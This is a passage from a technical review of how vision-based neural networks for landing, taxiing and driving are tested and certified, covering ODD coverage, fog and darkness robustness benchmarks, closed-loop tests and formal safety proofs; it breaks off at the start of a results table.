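Covering only pairs of values takes fewer tests because it ignores interactions among three or more parameters. Ten parameters with five intervals each have 15,000 combinations of three values, and 50 tests can contain at most 6,000 of them. In collision avoidance, for example, an aircraft 500 ft below another and climbing at 1,000 ft/min will reach the same height in 30 seconds. Three separate tests could cover 500 ft with 1,000 ft/min, 500 ft with 30 seconds, and 1,000 ft/min with 30 seconds without any of them ending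 with the aircraft at the same height.

Similarly, glare may wash out the runway markings in a landing camera's image only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the aircraft is approaching towards the sun. Covering every pair of conditions, rather than every combination, is sensible if one or two conditions cause most failures, but nobody knows in advance whether that is true of a particular neural network. The DLR rule of filling every required cell avoids this assumption but requires many more tests.

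### Getting the proportions right

A complete set of test data may still contain conditions in the wrong proportions, which would distort any average calculated from it. In their study of representativeness, Stefani and colleagues compared simulation data from two collision-avoidance systems, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres, with a target distribution for each parameter. Their main measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

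D = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) is the share of the target distribution in interval x, and Q(x) is the share of the data. D is zero when the two distributions match. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating D below 0.05 as excellent and D of 0.5 or more as a failure, though EASA sets no such limits. They added a second measure, Cramér's V, because with so much data the chi-squared test that EASA names rejected even a parameter whose distribution matched the target almost exactly.

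The height differences in the vertical system's data filled 89.65 percent of the intervals, but their divergence of 1.04 was a clear failure. Most of the data lay within 500 ft of zero, while the target spread out to 2,800 ft on either side. Cramér's V for the same data was 0.17, which counts as good. The two measures disagree partly because empty intervals raise the divergence sharply. The target may also be partly at fault. Stefani and colleagues chose this bell curve by judgement, and they acknowledge that real encounters also tend to have small height differences.

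A good score on these measures can also hide a shortage of rare conditions. Suppose that fog accounts for 1 percent of landings but only 0.1 percent of the test images. The divergence, with natural logarithms, is then 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.001), or about 0.014, and Cramér's V is about 0.09. Both values count as excellent, even though fog's share of the test images is a tenth of what it should be. Stefani and colleagues also require at least one sample in every interval, which would catch a complete absence of fog, but a single foggy image would satisfy that rule.

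For vision-based landing, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, suggest that the developer deliberately include rare cases in the test data and weight them by how often they occur in operation. The test set can then contain plenty of fog without distorting the average. However, the developer needs a source for each weight, and airport weather records can supply one for fog but not for dirt on a camera lens.

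### From landing conditions to images

Cappi and colleagues worked through how to translate operating conditions into images, using the Landing Approach Runway Detection dataset (LARD), which combines synthetic images with frames from real landing videos. They intended the dataset for a system in which a neural network draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and conventional geometry calculates the aircraft's position from the corners.

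The ODD started as a cone of aircraft positions. The aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) from its aiming point on the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side. The ODD also limits its pitch, roll and yaw. Cappi and colleagues then added restrictions to make the network's task easier. The runway must be fully visible and have the standard striped marking at its start. The aircraft must not be in the approach cone of a second runway, because a detector can't identify which of two parallel runways the pilot intends to land on.

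For the network, this ODD still amounted to every image that a camera could record during such a landing. Geometry narrows this set of images. A runway 45 m wide, seen from 3 nautical miles (5,556 m) through a lens with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, is about 2,000 × 45/5,556 = 16 pixels wide, so the data have to include runways that small. The same kind of projection shows where in the image a runway can appear.

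Weather has no such simple projection. Cappi and colleagues suggest translating it into image properties such as contrast and brightness, with a required range for each. But fog removes more contrast from distant objects than from near ones. In fog with a visibility range of 1 km, markings 500 m away keep about 22 percent of their contrast, and markings 2 km away keep about 0.25 percent. A dim image taken in clear air could have the same average contrast as a foggy one and still show the entire runway. If the requirement specified only average contrast, both images would fall into the same cell, and a test with the dim image would count as covering the fog.

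Other requirements concern which visual features the network should use. Cappi and colleagues sort the contents of a scene by how much a person would need them to recognise a runway. The runway's four-sided shape and main markings are essential. Tyre marks and the control tower help, but the network must also work without them. The colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference, so if analysis shows that the network relies on it, the developer should change the training data or retrain the network. A separate list contains features that suggest the scene is not a runway, such as the cars and central divider of a motorway.

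The most consequential restriction came from Google Earth Studio, which Cappi and colleagues used to generate their synthetic images. It could produce neither bad weather nor realistic night scenes, which they didn't consider critical, so they limited the ODD to clear daylight without clouds or precipitation. This is legitimate as long as the system stays on the ground or hands over control in other conditions, but it means a dataset could satisfy every coverage requirement without a single foggy image. Cappi and colleagues later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can vary weather and light, and they regard the restriction as obsolete. However, their published quality checks apply to the clear-daylight version, and they left for future work whether synthetic images resemble real ones closely enough.

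### What full coverage would show

Counting cells can't reveal a condition that is missing from the list. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives a mild example, a network for use during take-off whose ODD ends at Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed that speed on take-off. Engineers would notice because they already measure speed, and they could then extend the limit or exclude cargo aircraft.

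A missing parameter is harder to notice. Kaakai and colleagues call data "novelty" if they lie inside the ODD as written but would have been outside it had the developer included one more parameter. TaxiNet's trouble with the aircraft's own shadow would be an example if the ODD describes light only by its brightness. Bright images with and without the shadow would then fall in the same cell, and a test without the shadow would be enough to count that cell as covered.

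Another DLR study, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argues that links between parameters are "almost impossible to define beforehand" when they depend on something like the weather. Its proposal is to derive the ODD from recorded operation instead. Each recorded condition gets a score function that equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance from it. The scores α₁, α₂ and so on combine into a single value:

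α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…

A new condition with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 from its two nearest records gets a combined score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and lies inside the ODD if this exceeds a threshold set with separate data. The method can capture relationships that no expert wrote down, and it excludes conditions far from any record. But somebody still has to choose which parameters to record, so if nobody recorded the shadow, this ODD would omit it just as one written by hand would.

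Even with the right parameters, a test on one image doesn't establish how the network will perform on the rest of its cell. Suppose a network fails on 10 percent of the images in each of ten foggy cells. Testing a single image from each cell would find no failure 35 percent of the time, and the developer could report full coverage. More tests per cell would help, but images within a cell can differ in ways the parameters don't describe.

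Stefani and colleagues accept this objection, describing coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety and as a complement to checking the network's behaviour. That modest claim is defensible because a developer who has never tested a network in fog at dusk has no results to support an argument that it works there, and the authority can see the omission in a list of empty cells. To get stronger evidence from each cell, they suggest deliberately inserting faults into the system and checking whether the tests expose them.

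## What do distribution-shift tests measure, and what have they found?

Distribution-shift tests measure how much worse a network performs in fog than in clear air, which a list of covered cells does not record. The tester scores a trained network, without further training, on clear images with known correct answers. The tester then degrades the same images in steps, scores the network again at each step, and plots the score against the severity. The network and the scenes stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the degradation.

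### The benchmark from 2019

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) gave these corruption tests their standard form. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, uses programs to corrupt test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that networks sort into 1,000 categories. The 15 types of corruption include several kinds of noise and blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as heavy compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so there are 75 corrupted versions of every test photograph.

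Some corruptions are much harder than others. To make the results comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. This gives a corruption error for each type:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, in percent. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a newer network, scored 76.7 overall and 66 in fog.

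A network can get a low mCE just by being more accurate overall. On clean images, ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9 percent, against AlexNet's 43.5 percent. The relative mCE corrects for this by subtracting each network's clean error rate before dividing. Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's average error rate to 80 percent and ResNet-50's to 62 percent. ResNet-50's corruption error is 62/80, or 78 percent, which looks like an improvement. But its error rate rose by 38.1 points and AlexNet's by only 36.5, so the relative figure is 104 percent. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in their results. Newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images than older ones, but lost at least as much accuracy when the images were corrupted.

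Studies of object detectors more often report a relative loss, the drop in a score divided by the score on clear images. A detector whose score falls from 0.692 to 0.272 has a relative loss of 61 percent.

ImageNet-C has become less informative for the newest networks, which learn from hundreds of millions of pictures collected from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection and easily found pictures with the same noise, blur and compression, so these corruptions no longer count as a distribution shift for these networks. Their replacement has six unusual distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures. Across 58 networks, scores had levelled off on ImageNet-C but varied widely on the new set. The new set is a better test of how a network handles unfamiliar images in general, but it gives little information about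 an aircraft's landing camera, because weather and lens faults don't produce distortions such as the mosaic.

Other researchers have extended corruption tests to new tasks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers object detection and segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel with a class such as road, car or sky. *Lost in Fog* (2026) covers vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and produce a driving plan and written reasoning. Its tests add noise, change the brightness to 0.4 or 1.6 times the original, and render fog at two densities.

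The fog levels in *Lost in Fog* show why severity labels need checking. The lighter fog has a scattering coefficient of 0.3 and a stated visibility of about 500 m, while the denser one has 0.7 and about 100 m. Under the fog law, visibility is inversely proportional to the scattering coefficient, so if the 500 m figure is right, the denser fog should have a visibility of about 214 m. At least one of the labels must be wrong, unless the two fogs use different distance scales.

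### Where the degraded images come from

Testers have four main sources of degraded images, and each gives up some realism or some control:

| Source | What the tester controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter applied to a photograph | Type and strength of the corruption, with an identical scene | Fog and other weather effects ignore distance |
| Fog rendered from depth | Visibility range, with an identical scene | Errors in depth, evenly spread fog, no added sensor noise |
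| Fog chamber or darkened room | Fog density or light level, with a real camera | Short distances and artificial scenes |
| Recording in real weather | Route, time and camera | Severity is hard to choose, and other conditions change with the weather |

Filters work well for faults inside the camera, such as noise or dead pixels, which don't depend on the scene. They work much less well for fog. ImageNet-C draws its fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which generates random cloud-like textures without taking distance into account, so the fog can hide a nearby kerb and leave a distant lorry visible.

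Rendering fog from depth solves this problem by applying the fog law to each pixel, using its distance from the camera. *FogDrive* takes the distances from a driving simulator. Mohamed and Huang estimate them from a single photograph with a second neural network. Its estimates are sometimes wrong for transparent surfaces and fine detail, which then get the wrong amount of fog. The method also leaves shadows sharp, although real fog softens them. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) rendered fog with visibility ranges of 30, 50 and 75 m onto an older set of street recordings, partly because recordings in real fog usually lack visibility labels.

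Simulators also let testers vary several conditions together. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) varied cloud, rain, fog density and the position of the sun, and found that dense fog and darkness significantly degraded detection. Its fog density is a simulator setting from 0 to 100 percent, so testers would have to convert it before comparing it with a visibility sensor's reading.

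Fog chambers put real droplets in front of a real camera, but they are short. Mohamed and Huang mention a 30 m chamber whose measurements were used to model fog's effect on laser sensors. In fog with a visibility range of 100 m, an object at the far end of such a chamber keeps 41 percent of its contrast. The car in the earlier stopping example had to detect an obstacle 90 m away, which would keep only 7 percent. A tester could get 7 percent at 30 m by thickening the fog until visibility fell to about 33 m, but the obstacle would then look three times as wide as it would at 90 m. Darkened rooms have a similar limitation. They can reproduce a sensor's real noise at a known light level, but not a dark road with oncoming headlights a few hundred metres away.

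Recordings in real weather avoid all these artefacts. Two earlier datasets are still widely used. ACDC has 4,006 images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night, with matching images taken in clear conditions. Seeing Through Fog was recorded over about 10,000 km of driving with cameras, radar and laser sensors. As *FogDrive* points out, neither has a calibrated scale of fog density, and light and traffic also change in real fog. A lower score on the foggy images could therefore have several causes.

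Newer datasets organise the conditions more systematically. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) used a car with five cameras to record four types of route, each in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light. It also recorded one route in good light, making 25 scenarios in total. No scenario is dedicated to fog at night, because fog and darkness are treated as separate conditions. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about real recordings in bad weather, for testing models that answer in words. It also annotates the recordings for observability, because light rain may hide much less of a scene than dense fog.

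### Driving in graded fog

FogDrive tested YOLOv8, a common object detector, on simulated street scenes at three fog densities, with 7,188 images at each density. It scored the detector by average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least half of their combined area.

| Visibility range | Detector trained on clear images | Same detector after the best fog-removal software | Detector trained on that fog density |
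|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.692 | not applicable | not applicable |
| 165 m | 0.561 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 0.459 | 0.559 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.647 |

The detector trained on clear images failed mostly by missing vehicles. It found 62 percent of them in clear air and 25 percent in the densest fog, while the share of its detections that were correct fell only from 81 to 69 percent. Fog-removal software recovered between 40 and 50 percent of the lost score. The software that restored the images most faithfully led to no better detection than a simple method from 2009, so a tester can't judge such software by how closely its output resembles the clear image.

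Training on fog appears to nearly solve the problem, but each figure in the last column belongs to a separate detector for one fog density, so a car would have to know the density to choose the right one. At 100 m, training on fog even beat the clear-air score. FogDrive attributes this to fog hiding distracting background while the labelled vehicles, all within 100 m, stay visible.

The fog law also adds no sensor noise. In the 50 m fog, the difference between black and white shrinks from 255 shades of grey to about 4 at a distance of 70 m. A network can learn to use those 4 shades in a noise-free rendering, but a real camera's noise might well swamp them.

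### Ten levels of fog and the cost in clear air

The drone-detection study of October 2026 has a finer scale of severity and also measured what fog training costs in clear weather. Levy Birkental and colleagues trained two versions of the same detector on videos of drones. One version saw only clear images, while the other saw an equal mix of clear images and images with artificial fog. They trained each version three times from different random starting points and tested it on 91 separate videos. Average precision on the strict measure, which rewards closely fitting boxes, was as follows at six of the eleven conditions:

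| Fog coefficient β | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 0.09 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.11 | 0.047 | 0.314 |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.093 |

The lightest fog caused about a third of the clear-trained detector's total drop in performance. At β = 0.07 it found 38 percent of the drones, down from 92 percent in clear air. The boxes it still drew fitted the drones about as well as before, so the drop came from missed drones.

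Levy Birkental and colleagues repeated the test with evenly spread fog to see whether the collapse came from the thicker fog in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were. The score still fell fastest at the lighter levels, but it stayed well above the original results, going from 0.492 at the lightest level to 0.114 at the heaviest. The steep early decline therefore seems to be a real effect of fog density, while the placement of the fog explains part of the overall drop in the original test.

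Fog training raised the score at every fog level, by as much as 0.320, but lowered it by 0.052 (9.1 percent) in clear air. The average gain across the ten fog levels was about 0.22. If those levels are equally common, fog training improves the overall average only where fog is present for more than about 19 percent of operating time. At an airport with fog 2 percent of the time, the clear-trained detector would have the higher average but detect almost nothing in most of that fog. An operator who worries about drones arriving in fog could reasonably choose fog training despite its lower average.

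Mohamed and Huang found a similar drop in performance in road scenes. Training on a single fog density lowered the clear-weather score by 13 percent, while training on five densities lowered it by 8 percent. A developer could avoid this drop by switching between networks. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) recommends a small set of networks for clear weather, light fog and moderate fog, because the networks for lighter fog sometimes matched or beat the one for very heavy fog. The vehicle would then depend on a correct estimate of the fog density.

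Levy Birkental and colleagues simulated fog with the same formula in training and testing, and used no real fog. Their results show that a detector can learn to cope with fog simulated this way, but not how much of the gain would remain in real fog at an airport.

### Does synthetic fog predict results in real fog?

Mohamed and Huang's results suggest that the gain could disappear. They trained three versions of a detector on their street images, with and without synthetic fog. They tested each version on clear images, synthetic fog with 150 m visibility, and real foggy images from Seeing Through Fog.

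| Training images | Clear test | Synthetic fog test | Real fog test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.335 | 0.264 | 0.065 |
| Synthetic fog, 150 m | 0.293 | 0.319 | 0.063 |
| Synthetic fog, 50 to 300 m | 0.308 | 0.319 | 0.059 |

Fog training raised the score by 21 percent in the synthetic test but slightly lowered it in real fog. A developer who had run only the synthetic test would have chosen the network that did slightly worse in real fog.

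The real images also came from a different region and a different camera, which probably explains much of the fall to about 0.06. With scores that low, the small differences between the three versions may be weak evidence about fog itself. A detector trained on roughly 800 of the real foggy images scored 0.255 on a held-out part of the set. When Mohamed and Huang trained on synthetic fog first and real fog afterwards, the best result was only 0.012 higher, and they had to raise the training step size tenfold to get it. At the normal step size, the synthetic training made the result worse.

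Making synthetic fog look more realistic didn't improve detectors in a study by Mohamed and Huang. The 22 people who compared pairs of images judged the new fog more realistic than an older version 93 percent of the time, but detectors trained first on either kind of synthetic fog and then on real fog performed about equally well.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) asked whether networks that do well on synthetic corruptions also do well in real weather. They tested many segmentation networks, all trained on clear street scenes, on both the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C and ACDC, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that the synthetic scores predict the real ones perfectly, and 0 means that they don't help predict them.

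| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that researchers "do not need to go into the wild" to collect degraded images, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* repeats the claim. The other rows don't support it for fog or darkness. Squaring the correlation for fog shows that performance in synthetic fog accounts for only 12 percent of the variation in real-fog performance. Synthetic frost, a semi-transparent picture of ice crystals laid over the scene, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The average is useful for roughly ranking networks, but developers can't rely on it to predict performance in fog.

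This comparison used ImageNet-C's fog, which ignores distance, so it doesn't show how well depth-based fog would predict real results. Even a high correlation between synthetic and real results wouldn't mean that networks perform as well in real fog as in synthetic fog, because every network could still do far worse in real fog. The safest use of synthetic fog is probably to find a suspected weakness with little effort, then confirm it with real recordings.

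### Why an average score is not a risk

Hendrycks and Dietterich define a network's robustness as its expected accuracy when corruptions occur as often as they do in the real world. However, their mean corruption error (mCE) is a plain average over 15 types of corruption, so fog counts as much as elastic distortion, which stretches small patches of the image. The five severities also count equally, although light fog is more common than dense fog in most places.

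Suppose one network gets 10 percent of foggy images and 40 percent of heavily compressed images wrong, while another does the reverse. Both have an average error rate of 25 percent. If a car never heavily compresses its camera images, only the fog result matters of the two, and the first network would make a quarter as many errors in fog as the second. A developer therefore needs the error rate for each condition and an estimate of how often that condition occurs.

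Agnihotri and colleagues also report each network's worst score across the corruptions, which doesn't require estimating how often each corruption occurs. But the worst score depends on which corruptions the tester includes and how strong they are. Agnihotri and colleagues used only the middle severity, because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong for street scenes.

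Training on the tested corruptions can also make a score misleading. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage it, citing earlier experiments in which networks trained on one type of blur didn't cope with other types. A good score on an unfamiliar corruption is some evidence that the network will cope with others, but once the network has trained on that corruption, the score is evidence about that corruption alone. A developer whose car will drive in fog should still train it on fog, but can't then use the improved score as evidence that the car will cope with glare or a dirty lens.

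### Finding where performance collapses

Despite these limitations, a severity curve can show how quickly performance falls as conditions worsen, which a pass or fail result inside an envelope can't. Suppose a developer sets a visibility limit of 100 m and requires an average precision of 0.4. FogDrive's clear-trained detector would pass at 100 m with 0.459, but its score drops to 0.272 at 50 m, so fog denser than the sensor reported could take it well below the requirement. The slope of the curve near the limit indicates how much an error in measured visibility would matter.

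A curve can also show that interpolating between test levels is unsafe. A straight line between the clear-trained drone detector's scores in clear air and in the thickest fog gives about 0.22 at β = 0.09, but the measured score was 0.088. Testing more levels leaves smaller gaps, and a developer can add tests where the score falls fastest.

Each curve holds for only one network and one task. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite an earlier fog-adapted detector of everyday objects whose score stayed stable across the same ten fog levels. The score of their own fog-trained drone detector fell from 0.496 to 0.093. They suggest that a drone against a plain sky has little contrast to lose. A developer therefore can't rely on a curve measured on another system, even one tested in identical fog.

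Average precision counts missed vehicles at every distance, including many that are no threat, and scores each image separately, so it doesn't measure how often a car would fail. A car that misses an obstacle in one image may detect it in the next, when it is closer, and still have room to stop.

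## When does a perception error become a control failure?

A detector that misses a stalled car in half of all images can be nearly harmless or very dangerous, depending on which images it misses. Suppose the camera takes 20 images a second. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the car ten times in a row is 0.5¹⁰, about 1 in 1,000. But if fog hides the car for half a second on every other approach, the chance is 1 in 2, and a vehicle moving at 30 m/s covers 15 m in that half second. A test on separate images would give the detector the same score in both cases.

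A test on separate images is open-loop. The tester chooses the images in advance, so a wrong command does not affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the command moves the vehicle, and the next image shows the view from its new position.

### Errors that average out and errors that last

Suppose a controller keeps a car in the middle of its lane. At step t the car is y(t) metres to the side of the centre, and the network's estimate of that distance has an error e(t). The controller removes a tenth of the estimated offset at each step:

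y(t+1) = y(t) − 0.1(y(t) + e(t))

This is the same as 0.9y(t) − 0.1e(t), so each step subtracts a tenth of the new error and shrinks the effect of all earlier ones by 10 percent. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the variance V of the car's position settles where V = 0.81V + 0.0025, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.11 m. If the error is instead a constant 0.5 m, the car settles 0.5 m to the side, where the estimate is zero and the controller stops correcting.

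Most real errors lie between these extremes. The table shows what happens when each error is correlated with the one before, for errors that follow a bell curve and always have a standard deviation of 0.5 m:

| Correlation between successive errors | Standard deviation of the car's position | Share of time more than 1 m off centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 m | practically none |
| 0.5 | 0.19 m | less than 1 in 10 million |
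| 0.9 | 0.35 m | 0.5 percent |
| 0.99 | 0.48 m | 3.6 percent |

Fog, glare and damage tend to produce lasting errors. A low sun can wash out the same stretch of lane marking in dozens of successive images, and a camera knocked out of alignment produces the same error until someone recalibrates it. Sensor noise in the dark changes with every image, so more of its effect averages out.

Smoothing the estimates doesn't remove a lasting error. Engineers often use a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) points out that the filter assumes the noise is white, meaning that each error is independent of the others, and has a known variance. Averaging 25 independent errors of 0.5 m leaves about 0.1 m, but averaging the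 same error 25 times leaves 0.5 m, and a filter that assumes white noise would report the same small uncertainty in both cases.

A fixed set of test images can also leave out the positions where errors matter most. Suppose a broken network always estimates that the car is exactly in the centre. If the test images were recorded while a good driver kept the car within about 0.1 m of the centre, the network's error never exceeds about 0.1 m, and it scores far better than the noisy network in the example. In closed loop, a controller that relies on this network never corrects the car's position, so if a gust pushes the car 1 m sideways, the car stays there.

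### TaxiNet in closed loop

Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator that moved the aircraft according to the steering command and then rendered the next image. Each run lasted 30 seconds and began up to 8 m from the centreline. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there. In most of the runs that failed this requirement, the aircraft stayed on the runway, but in 9.1 percent of all runs it left the runway.

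Some of the worst runs began between 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, where another runway crosses and interrupts the centreline and edge markings. In these runs, TaxiNet steered the aircraft completely off the runway. This stretch is 7.5 percent of the 2,000 m tested, so bad estimates there would barely affect average accuracy over images from the whole runway, even though an aircraft taxiing the full length has to cross the intersection.

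The aircraft's own shadow also causes a lasting error because it stays in view while the aircraft taxis. Fremont and colleagues switched off shadows in the simulator to confirm that the shadow had caused the irregular afternoon results, and the fluctuations disappeared.

They then retrained the network on a wider range of conditions, in two versions. The first used randomly chosen conditions and met the requirement in 82 percent of runs. The second used conditions spread more evenly over the range and met it in 83 percent. These figures don't show how much more often the first version left the runway, which it did in 3.9 percent of runs, compared with 0.6 percent for the second. The second version still handled the intersection badly.

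### Driving simulators

Researchers now routinely run closed-loop tests of end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path. One common benchmark, Bench2Drive, has 220 routes in the CARLA driving simulator, with 44 kinds of traffic situation and 23 weather conditions (*BLUE*, 2026). Its success rate is the share of routes the model completes without an infraction. The benchmark also reports an open-loop score, which measures the distance between planned and recorded paths (*Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

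These tests provide little evidence about fog or darkness. Bench2Drive groups its situations by driving skill, such as merging or emergency braking, and its overall success rate combines all weather conditions. If the routes are spread evenly, each weather condition has fewer than ten. Even ten successes out of ten would only rule out failure rates above 26 percent at 95 percent confidence, because a model that fails 26 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing all ten routes (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

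The simulators also have limits. *DriveE2E* (2025) recreates 800 traffic scenes from 15 real intersections, but the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. If the tested car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, the car behind still follows its recorded path. *DriveE2E* also acknowledges that CARLA's images have limited realism, which matters more when testing how a network handles degraded images.

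### A robot arm in a dark room

The most direct recent results with real cameras come from a robot arm. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, used a vision-language-action model to control an arm with two cameras. The arm had to put a cube in a box or a cup on a coaster. The table gives successful trials, with and without a second network that repairs each image before the model receives it:

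| Condition | Cube | Cup | Cube, repaired images | Cup, repaired images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Artificial motion blur | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Dimmed room, noise added to images | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Artificial darkening | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Fang and colleagues also ran the model open-loop on recorded images and measured how far, in degrees, its planned joint movements differed from a human operator's. Artificial rain, snow, haze, noise and compression changed this error by at most 8 percent, even at full strength. Blur raised it by 15 percent at a severity of 0.2 and by 134 percent at the maximum of 1, and full darkening raised it by 117 percent. The open-loop test therefore correctly identified blur and darkness as the main dangers, but nobody could have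 predicted from the error alone that blur at a severity of 0.6 would make 37 of 40 attempts fail. No one tested rain, snow or haze on the real arm, so the evidence for the model's apparent tolerance of them comes only from recorded images.

In the logged runs with blur, the gripper reached the object, then opened and closed between 4 and 13 times per run without completing the task. After each failed grasp, the model received another blurred image of much the same scene and commanded another grasp. In the dimmed room, the arm hardly approached the objects.

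Artificial darkening and the dimmed room gave opposite results, but they weren't equally dark. The formula for artificial darkening kept about 28 percent of the brightness. In the dimmed room, the main camera recorded only about 13 percent of its normal brightness, with a similar amount of added noise. Good results with artificial darkening would have been a poor predictor of results in the real room.

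The success rate with clean images is also uncertain. Fang and colleagues note that 20 successes in 20 trials put the rate above 86 percent at 95 percent confidence. For the repaired blurry images, 19 successes in 20 trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22 percent.

### Proving safety for every error within a bound

Each closed-loop run tests one sequence of errors, but a proof can cover every sequence in which no error exceeds a stated size. In the lane-keeping example, suppose the error is never more than 0.5 m in either direction. If the car is within 0.5 m of the centre, its next offset is at most 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 m, so it never leaves this band. The proof allows for the worst error at every step, so it holds whether the errors are independent or constant.

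The band is a safe set, which means the system can't leave it once inside. The error bound may differ from state to state, and the proof depends mainly on the bound at the edge. At a distance L from the centre, the largest possible next offset is 0.9L + 0.1E, where E is the error bound at that position. This stays within L only if E is no greater than L. An error larger than the car's true offset can give the estimate the wrong sign and make the controller steer outwards. The broken network that always reports the centre has an error exactly equal to the offset, so it leaves no allowance for a gust.

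An engineer can also start from this requirement and work back to the network. The engineer replaces the camera and network with a simple rule that gives a range of possible estimates for each true position, with ranges narrow enough for the proof to succeed. The engineer then measures how often the real network's estimates fall within those ranges. Hsieh and others (2022) called such replacements "safe approximate abstractions". The proof is exact for the replacement, but it is linked to the real network only by the percentage of estimates on test images that fall within the ranges. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that formal models of perception and similar substitutes either miss some of the variation in real images or are too hard to analyse together with the controller.

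### Putting an image generator inside the proof

Another way to get a bound is to calculate it from the network itself. This requires specifying which images the network could receive, but nobody can write down every pixel pattern that looks like a runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a second network to produce runway images for the taxiing problem. It takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that vary the picture, and outputs an image of 8 by 16 pixels. The two networks connected together form a single function from four numbers to a steering command.

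The proof then goes as follows:

1. Divide all positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use a verification program to calculate limits on the steering angle that hold for every state in the cell and every image the generator can produce there.
3. From these limits, work out every cell that the aircraft could reach in the next step.
4. Starting from the cells outside the runway, work backwards and mark each cell from which the aircraft might get there.

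The controller will keep an aircraft that starts in any unmarked cell on the runway, as long as the camera's images resemble the generator's. A marked cell may still be safe, because the calculated limits can be wider than the real ones. Katz and colleagues found that nearly all starts with a reasonably small heading error were safe. They also showed that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error of no more than 10 degrees would reach a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there.

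These results don't conflict with TaxiNet's failures in the tests by Fremont and colleagues, because those tests used a different network and a wider range of conditions. Katz and colleagues trained their generator on 10,000 simulated images from a 200 m stretch of runway, and left other weather and times of day to future work. They measured how far each training image was from the nearest one the generator could produce. This check is useful, but it can't reveal conditions missing from the training images. The proof also needed very small images, whereas the originals were colour images of 200 by 360 pixels, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024).

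Recent work has extended such proofs to emergency braking. In a benchmark introduced by Cai and colleagues, a simulated car starts up to 60 m from an obstacle, travelling at up to 30 m/s, and a network estimates the distance from 32-by-32-pixel images. Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and counted a cell as unsafe if the program found any crash that starts in it.

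| Images and method | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
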